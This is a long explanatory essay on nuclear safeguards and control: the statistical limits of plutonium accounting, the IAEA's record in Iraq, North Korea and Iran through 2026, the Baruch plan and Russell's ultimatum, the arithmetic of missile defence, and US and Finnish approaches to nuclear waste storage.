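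The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still. To keep false alarms down to 5%, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 times the typical error, or 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of setting it off, the true loss has to exceed that threshold by the same amount again:

smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

Miller's own estimate for Japan's Rokkasho plant, with its slightly smaller throughput, was 246 kg, more than 30 bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure. If someone took 8 kg from the 8-tonne plant, the alarm would sound about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing.

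Lyman thought inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as airport security does. This would help very little at a plant of this size, where even a 20% false-alarm rate would give inspectors only a 23% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss.

The IAEA had already conceded that it could not meet the goal of detecting one significant quantity at such plants. It adopted a looser standard based on what its instruments could detect, then dropped that standard from its revised criteria in 1991. Lyman suspected that this hid an embarrassing weakness. Miller argued that the agency should judge itself by its original goals, partly because strict accounting also protects plants from theft by their own staff.

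The agency's main defence is that it supplements accounting with cameras, seals and radiation detectors, which anyone removing plutonium would also have to get past. In July 1990 the American Physical Society published J. E. Lovett's article *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective*. Plants can also draw up balances more often. With monthly balances, the 8-tonne plant would handle 667 kg per period, and the smallest reliably detectable loss would fall to 22 kg.

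That works better against a sudden theft than a slow one. Small monthly losses can stay below the alarm threshold, and an instrument that always reads slightly high or low repeats the error every month. A study released by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that inspectors would miss their goals for detecting slow diversion even at a plant handling 1.5 tonnes a year, unless its designers added features to help them. Plants handling 8 to 10 tonnes a year would need more than those features.

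Lyman describes several shortfalls that took years to explain. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, and the operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment. The operator resisted opening the equipment until an American pressure group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning and replacing the equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg. In 2003 Japan admitted a 206 kg shortfall that had built up since 1977 at a neighbouring plant, and within months revised the figure to 59 kg.

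At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked 190 kg of plutonium into a sealed part of the building. Nobody noticed for eight months, although the leak was beside a tank used to account for nuclear material. The accounting staff still noticed before the safety staff, some of whose instruments were broken.

None of these cases turned out to involve a diversion to weapons, but inspectors, who aim to detect a loss within a month, could not rule out diversion for years. This gap has physical as well as political causes, and it is wider at larger plants.

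### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and accounted for the uranium Iraq had declared. They saw only the declared buildings, while thousands of people were working on a bomb elsewhere at Tuwaitha and at several secret sites.

The IAEA discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, inspectors found documents on bomb design and spent four days in a Baghdad car park because they refused to hand the documents back.

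They also learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection. Inspectors visited every six months, so the programme might have got a long way before anyone noticed if the war had not stopped it.

Iraq had chosen secrecy partly because an open programme was vulnerable to attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to start a determined secret weapons programme.

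The inspectors still had fairly good knowledge of the declared uranium, but that uranium accounted for a shrinking part of the danger. The system's designers had expected a cheating government to take material from a declared plant, but as enrichment technology spread, a government could build an undeclared plant instead.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its governing board approved in 1997. A government that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. The agency also began to assess each country as a whole, which Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) list as the most recent stage in the system's development.

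Governments can refuse the protocol, and some have. An IAEA brochure counts 136 states with one in force, an increase of about a third in a decade, and adds that funding has not kept pace with demand. The protocol makes a large difference to what the agency can conclude. Figures from the early 2020s, given by Hiroshima for Peace, divide the countries with full safeguards agreements into three groups:

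- For 72 countries, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use.
- For 60, it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material, and could vouch only for what they had declared.
- For 45 without a protocol in force, it could also vouch only for declared material.

Once the IAEA finds no sign of secret activity in a country, it may check declared material there less often. Lyman objected that this weakens basic accounting, and the agency's head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find every secret site. Checking less often is reasonable for a country like Canada, but a mistaken conclusion about secret activity can also weaken the checks on declared material.

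### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin until 1992. It declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel on a single occasion in 1990.

Inspectors took samples from the plant and worked out when North Korea had extracted plutonium. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the extraction happened. The samples gave several dates instead of one, which meant that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold the waste.

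In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. In June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

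The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned to its main nuclear site in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

The inspectors did much better detective work than in Iraq and succeeded within a year. But the IAEA could not force access to the waste sites, and the governments it warned could only bargain. The freeze held back plutonium production for eight years. That was a real achievement for containment, but it depended on a political deal that either side could abandon. Once North Korea withdrew its consent, the inspectors lost their access and most of their knowledge of the program.

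### Iran

Iran concealed an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. The UN Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran limited its enrichment and gave inspectors unusually wide access, including to the workshops that made centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

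In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped giving early notice of new facilities, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It also ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where it was sending them, and a secret plant would have needed centrifuges.

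On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed for years to explain undeclared material and activities at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

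The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told its board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November (2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding details of Iran's uranium.

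In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked to inspect them, but Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and all inspections stopped.

Since then, inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power station, in June and again in September, as the IAEA's June report and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026) describe. By November 2026 the agency's knowledge of Iran looked like this:

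| Subject | Last good information | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power station | September 2026 | Inspected |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | June 2025 | Amount and location unknown |
| Centrifuges | February 2021, from the workshops | Number unknown |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | None; inspectors have never seen it | Exact location and contents unknown |
| Undeclared sites | February 2021, under the Additional Protocol | No credible assurance possible |

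The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, and it had verified all but 8 kg of this. The material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and 60% is close to weapons grade. Inspectors should check such material every month under the IAEA's guidelines, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). By mid-November 2026 they had not seen Iran's stock for 17 months.

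The air strikes were closer to a decisive fix than anything inspectors can do. They removed much of Iran's known ability to enrich uranium, but they also ended most of the remaining inspections and left the uranium unaccounted for. The danger may well be lower than before if the uranium is buried under rubble, but it could be higher if Iran has moved it to a hidden plant, and nobody outside Iran can say which is true. Iraq's response to the bombing of Osirak is a reason for concern, although it is only one case.

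Iran argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also worries that others could misuse information gathered by inspectors, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about its programme. These fears are understandable for a country at war, but Iran had cut back inspectors' access four years before the bombing began. The IAEA maintains that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

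Political support for enforcing that rule has been weak. The agency's statute requires the board to report a breach to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the board repeatedly put this off to give Iran more time. The board finally reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Security Council, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After the board reported Iran in 2006, the council did pass a series of sanctions.

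On 19 November 2026, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at another board meeting (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). In Iran, inspectors first had less access and then knew less, while the world powers had been growing less willing to act together since 2018.

### The treaty in 2026

The same divisions affected the conference that NPT members normally hold every five years to review the treaty. After four weeks in New York, it ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022.

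Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, president of the 2026 NPT Review Conference, cut the draft document from 13 pages to eight in search of a compromise. The biggest obstacle was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The final draft also dropped a paragraph on North Korea, the only country to have left the treaty and built a bomb. Viet decided not to put the document to the members.

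Iran was part of the problem, but the five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Many countries without nuclear weapons regard disarmament as the nuclear powers' side of the bargain. If they stop expecting it, they have less reason to accept demanding inspections or punish a country that refuses them.

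The failure has no immediate legal effect. The treaty and every safeguards agreement stay in force, and the next conference is in 2031. Viet nevertheless called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, is more measured, saying that members still support the treaty strongly in words but have done little to follow through. Only North Korea has left, which suggests that most governments still value the treaty.

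### How much safeguards have achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In late 2026 there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly since the treaty took effect. Six countries acquired them in the 25 years before 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them. Only four have done so in the 56 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Over the same period, many more countries gained the skill and money to build a bomb.

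Most of the countries that built bombs were never under full safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and allow inspections only at particular facilities. South Africa joined after giving up its weapons. No country is known to have made a bomb from material that the IAEA was inspecting under a full safeguards agreement.

This record is good, but it does not prove that inspections caused it. Kennedy's forecast was partly about which countries would be able to build a bomb, and many that could have built one never wanted to. The countries most willing to join the treaty may have been the ones least interested in nuclear weapons.

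The historian Francis Gavin gives American power much of the credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he describes how the United States used military protection, sanctions and threats to keep other countries, including its own allies, from acquiring the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan both dropped weapons programmes under American pressure. If Gavin is right, the slow spread depends heavily on alliances that could weaken whatever happens to the inspections.

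In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for how likely each country was to join. They could not fully determine from statistics what governments privately intended, and they measured treaty membership, not the quality of inspections.

The two explanations also overlap. Washington could press North Korea in 1993 partly because inspectors had shown that its declaration was false. Inspections can reassure people as well as warn them. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had secretly built and dismantled six bombs, the IAEA examined its records and uranium stock and found no sign that it had kept any weapons, so its neighbours did not have to rely on its word alone.

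## Plans to end the nuclear danger outright

Governments settled for inspecting each other's nuclear plants only after a far more ambitious plan had failed. In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The committee asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how the world could control atomic energy. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed taking every dangerous nuclear activity out of national control.

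They had first studied a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it would not work. Most of the steps in producing nuclear power are also steps towards a bomb, so a government could legally build nearly everything it needed for one and then break its promise. Rival governments would fear this and have a motive to start secret work of their own.

The consultants also doubted that anyone could run such a system. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments and accounts. The inspectors would be foreigners with special legal privileges, and the consultants expected Americans to resent them as much as anyone else would. Few able scientists would want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind and might not recognise a new way of making bomb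 material.

### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and generate electricity with fuel leased from the Authority. Even so, about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own reactors, because making fuel for the safer reactors would produce about as much power as those reactors did.

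Ownership would make cheating much easier to spot. If any country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out where the ore went, but if only the Authority could mine it, finding any other mine would be enough to prove a violation. The consultants called this a "red light". Today's safeguards lack this advantage because a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may enrich uranium as long as it declares the plant.

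The plan would have abolished national arsenals, but the work of control would have continued indefinitely. The Authority would have had to keep searching for uranium, stay ahead in research and revise the line between safe and dangerous activities. The consultants put part of that line in the wrong place because they believed that the Authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb without a major technical effort. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these proposals, point out that it is not technically possible to make fuel that nobody can turn to weapons.

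The plan would also have concentrated a great deal of power in one organisation, which would have held the world's supply of bomb material, its knowledge of bomb design and half of a new energy industry. The consultants wanted to spread the organisation's plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. A seizure would warn other countries, which could then take over the plants in their own territory.

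This safeguard had a serious drawback. If the Authority collapsed, several countries would be left with plants that could make bomb material, at a time when only the United States had built any bombs. The consultants thought the American monopoly would disappear within five to twenty years anyway, so they were comparing their plan with an arms race they expected.

### Baruch's version

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining. In the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the rules.

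Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all agreed, so each of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters because he thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

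Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary Henry Wallace all thought Baruch was wrong to concentrate on the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and the other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

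### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union, while the United States could keep making bombs until much later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the plan having given up little. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The consultants had used the same point to reassure Americans, writing in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

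On 19 June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and left each government to punish violations under its own laws. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) that Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances". At the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), he objected that the American plan would preserve one country's monopoly and postpone a ban on the weapons indefinitely. But under his own plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone had built a system to check on the Soviet Union.

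The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals in late December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. A US Energy Department history, OSTI's *international control*, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

A fairer timetable would probably not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials did not want to give up their bombs either, and expected to stay ahead for years. Even with better diplomacy, inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to bomb Soviet plants.

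The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The plan might have prevented this arms race, but it needed the consent of a rival that had the most to lose by agreeing early.

### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a world government that controlled all major weapons, and thought the West should force the Soviet Union to agree to this while only the United States had the bomb. Otherwise, he feared, two nuclear powers would sooner or later go to war. In December 1947 he proposed an alliance strong enough to tell the Soviet Union that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He thought the Soviet Union would probably give way. If it did not, he believed that the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government.

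Several American generals favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening atomic attacks on Soviet nuclear plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Few Americans wanted another war, and the government was too confident of its nuclear lead to see an urgent need for one. It also knew very little about the Soviet nuclear programme.

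Scholars still disagree about what Russell recommended. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes a call for immediate war from a threat that the speaker expects to succeed. He finds that Russell publicly made such threats from 1945 to 1947 but never called for an unconditional attack. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, likewise argues that Russell wanted to prevent a war by threatening one. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war. He had argued earlier that the distinction almost disappears when an ultimatum demands that a country give up its sovereignty.

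A letter that Russell wrote to Walter Marseille in May 1948 supports the harsher reading. Russell still wanted to impose a world government, but by then he was recommending a threat that he expected to fail: "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

Russell's later accounts were inconsistent. In 1951 he admitted that he had once hoped threats would make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter the following year. Asked in a 1959 BBC interview whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", adding that he had thought the Soviet Union would probably give way. In his autobiography he blamed his earlier denials on a faulty memory. Perkins finds this hard to believe, given the 1951 admission, and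 suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from the letter's contents.

Russell compared a one-time risk now with a larger danger later. Suppose a later war would do ten times as much harm as one fought before the Soviet Union had the bomb. If the later war is certain, threatening war now reduces the harm even if the threat is certain to start a war. If the later war has only a 5% chance, the threat reduces expected harm only if it has less than a 50% chance of starting a war. Russell's case was therefore strongest if a later war was almost inevitable. It also required a quick victory, which was doubtful when the United States had so few bombs, and a world government that could stop every country from building them afterwards.

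Perkins thinks Russell underestimated the chance that the two sides would coexist, as they did until the Soviet Union collapsed. Their coexistence may have depended on a good deal of luck, but it shows that a later war was not certain. Russell came to support coexistence in the 1950s, when both sides had hydrogen bombs, and became a leader of the movement for nuclear disarmament.

### Reagan's missile shield

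Baruch's and Russell's plans both needed the Soviet Union to give in. Missile defence seemed to avoid this problem because a country could build it alone. On 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Weinberg had credited fear of the hydrogen bomb with preventing large wars. Reagan wanted people to be safe without relying on that fear.

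Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative paid for research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. A long-range missile is easiest to see during its first few minutes, while its engines are burning, and hitting it then destroys all the warheads it carries. But the defender has very little time and needs a weapon nearby. After the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes, and the attacker can release light decoys that follow the same path. In the last minute or so, the atmosphere slows the decoys and exposes the warheads, but by then each interceptor can protect only a small area.

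In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research to find out whether lasers and particle beams could defend against ballistic missiles. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, had said in 1985 that any defence must also be able to survive an attack on itself, and that adding to it must cost less than the extra missiles an opponent would need to overcome it. No design convincingly met both conditions.

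The project also hindered disarmament. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted on confining missile defence work to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the talks ended without a deal. The Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993, after the United States had spent about $30 billion on it without deploying a shield.

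### How good a shield has to be

Suppose that a defence stops each warhead with probability p, and that each interception succeeds or fails independently. If an enemy launches n warheads, then

chance that none gets through = pⁿ

If a defence has a 95% chance of stopping each of 100 warheads, its chance of stopping all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, five would get through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, the defence would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each one.

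| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none of 5 gets through | Chance that none of 100 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

A defender can improve these odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, the chance that ten all miss is roughly 0.1%. Firing ten at each of 100 warheads would take 1,000 interceptors. Firing six at each of five warheads would take only 30 and give a 92% chance of stopping them all.

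This calculation is relevant to the existing US defence of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. They have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests since 1999. On that record they might stop a handful of simple missiles, but could do very little against an attack by Russia, which has well over a thousand warheads ready to use.

Even these figures overstate the defence's chances, because failures are often not independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next, and a software fault could disable all of them. If there is a 5% chance of such a shared failure, the chance of stopping every warhead cannot exceed 95%, however many interceptors the defender buys. A country that took greater risks because it relied on its missile defence would be exposed to a single failure that could defeat the whole system.

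### Golden Dome

President Trump revived Reagan's aim in January 2025 by ordering a missile shield over the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. That May he promised to finish Reagan's work by "forever ending the missile threat to the American homeland". He expected the shield to cost $175 billion, to be working within about three years and to stop nearly every missile. The plan combined interceptors on land and in orbit, guided by satellites. It was meant to stop cruise missiles and fast, manoeuvring hypersonic missiles as well as the ballistic missiles Reagan had worried about.

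The orbiting interceptors are the most expensive part. They have to fly low enough to reach a missile while its engines are burning, and at that height they circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most of them are over the wrong place when an enemy launches. An American Physical Society study published in 2025 estimated that stopping ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles launched close together would take about 16,000 interceptors, or about 1,600 for each missile. An enemy can therefore force the defender to buy thousands more interceptors by adding a few missiles at one site.

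In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a much smaller system, with orbiting interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles, would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Cheaper rockets had cut its earlier estimates by more than a third, but the defender would still have to build the interceptors and replace them every few years as they fall back to Earth. Golden Dome would therefore also be a form of containment, requiring heavy spending for as long as it was maintained.

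### Whether a partial shield makes war more likely

A shield that stops some missiles is most useful to a country that attacks first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one also has a shield that can stop 100. If its rival launches all its warheads, 900 get through. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads, only 100 remain, and the shield can stop them all.

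Its leaders may have no intention of doing this, but the rival cannot be sure. It can build more warheads, find ways round the shield or prepare to launch as soon as it thinks an attack has begun, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. Reagan acknowledged in his 1983 speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like preparation for aggression.

The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002 so that it could defend itself against countries such as North Korea. In 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as an answer to American missile defence. Russia might have wanted some of these weapons anyway, but the cruise missile and the drone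 both avoid interceptors designed to hit ballistic missiles in space.

Supporters of missile defence reply that an imperfect shield is still worth having. Stopping half of 100 warheads could save millions of lives. A shield could also stop a missile launched by accident, and might discourage an enemy from firing just one or two to frighten the United States into backing down. An attacker who doesn't know which warheads will get through has to launch a larger attack, which carries a much greater risk of retaliation.

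These are good arguments for a limited defence against North Korea, which has few missiles. They are weaker against Russia or China, because either can respond to a larger shield by building more weapons. The lives the shield would save in an attack then have to be weighed against a greater chance of an attack. A small shield might avoid this reaction if rivals believed it would stay small. Interceptors in orbit make that harder to believe, since they pass over every country and their owner can keep launching more.

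## Nuclear waste: guarding it or burying it

Used fuel from nuclear reactors stays dangerous for many thousands of years, longer than any government has lasted. People can store it on the surface and guard it, or bury it so deep that nobody needs to guard it. The choice depends mainly on how long they can trust institutions to keep guarding it.

Weinberg raised this problem in *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*, a 1972 essay in *Science*. He wrote that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an inexhaustible source of energy from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. In return they asked for "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. He stood by the bargain more than twenty years later in a sequel, which appeared in Japanese as *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996).

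Weinberg thought waste would be fairly easy to manage if intelligent people were always around to deal with surprises. Burial in salt would require much less of them, although someone might still have to stop people from drilling into the site. He cited the physicist Eugene Wigner's point that farming had also committed people to a settled social order. But farming feeds the people who do it, while guarding old waste only prevents harm, so the guards have a weaker reason to continue.

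### Two American rules

American regulators have made opposite assumptions about how long the guards will last. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote the main standard for *repositories*, deep underground sites for permanent disposal. The *Assurance requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations require the operator to guard a site for as long as is practicable. But the operator can count on guards for only the first 100 years when calculating how well the site will contain the waste.

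The calculation has to show that, over 10,000 years, releases have a less than 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a set limit and a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that limit. It also has to allow for people who have forgotten the site and drill into it while looking for oil or minerals. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations commits the federal government to keeping ownership of these sites, but the calculation still cannot rely on guarding after the first century.

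The US government applied to build a repository for spent reactor fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but withdrew the application in 2010 after a change of president. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the rule on storing spent fuel issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, partly because the agency had not examined the effects of never having a repository. The NRC stopped issuing final licences that depended on the rule until it had examined them.

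The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) covers three lengths of storage after a reactor closes. The agency expected a repository within 60 years, but it also considered storage for 160 years and indefinite storage. If storage were indefinite, workers would move the fuel into new casks and rebuild the storage site about once a century.

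| | Disposal standard | Continued storage analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Where the waste is | Deep underground | On the surface |
| Period considered | 10,000 years | Up to indefinite |
| Credit for active guarding | 100 years at most | No time limit |
| What contains the waste | Rock and engineered barriers | Casks that people inspect and replace |

The NRC expected institutions to last because no government would sensibly abandon something so dangerous, and because casks standing in the open are much harder to forget than a buried repository. The assumption was also practical, since the NRC could forecast very little if it had to guess how American society might collapse. It conceded that a permanent loss of control would probably be "catastrophic", but considered this too remote to calculate. It used accidents such as a dropped cask as a stand-in for a temporary lapse.

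Two of the agency's commissioners criticized this part of the draft. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC, objected that the staff had not adequately considered a loss of control, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. Kristine Svinicki wrote in a voting paper published by the NRC that the assumption needed "a more significant basis" than the wish to make reliable forecasts, and asked the staff to present their justification more prominently.

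Several states, a Native American community and environmental groups challenged the new rule in court and lost in June 2016. In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit called the assumption of lasting institutions "both reasonable and necessary" and told opponents of the policy to take their concerns to Congress. The ruling is weak evidence that institutions will last, because the judges asked only whether the agency had acted arbitrarily and gave its predictions considerable deference.

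The NRC says the two rules differ because engineers design a repository to be closed and left, and a surface store to be maintained. That describes the designs fairly, but it doesn't make the maintenance more likely to happen. Over 10,000 years, workers would have to replace the casks about 100 times. If each replacement had a 99% chance of happening, the chance that all of them would happen would be 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, each replacement would need a 99.99% chance. A late replacement might do little harm, since a cask could last longer than a century, but nobody has tested one for that long.

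The casks are massive steel and concrete containers cooled by air that circulates without pumps, and their record so far is excellent. By June 2014, American companies had filled more than 1,900 of them, and the NRC reported no safety problems in over 25 years of use. Researchers who opened one after 14 years found no damage that would affect its performance. Casks at the Fukushima plant came through the 2011 earthquake and tsunami without significant damage. For one site, the NRC estimated a person's yearly risk of fatal cancer from a stored cask at about 3 in 100 trillion. That estimate covers accidents such as earthquakes and plane crashes, but it doesn't cover what would happen if the casks were abandoned.

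Such good results make it easy to put off building a repository. The federal government promised to take the fuel and has to compensate power companies because it hasn't. In 2013 it expected to pay about $20 billion by 2020 and $500 million a year after that. The NRC thought these costs would push the government towards a permanent solution. By late 2026, the United States had about 95,000 tonnes of used fuel and still had no permanent place for it, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

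### Rock, clay and copper

Finland is the first country to license a repository for used reactor fuel. The site, Onkalo, is on the island of Olkiluoto and belongs to Posiva, a company owned by the country's two nuclear power producers. The repository has several barriers, so if one fails, the others still slow the escape of radioactive material.

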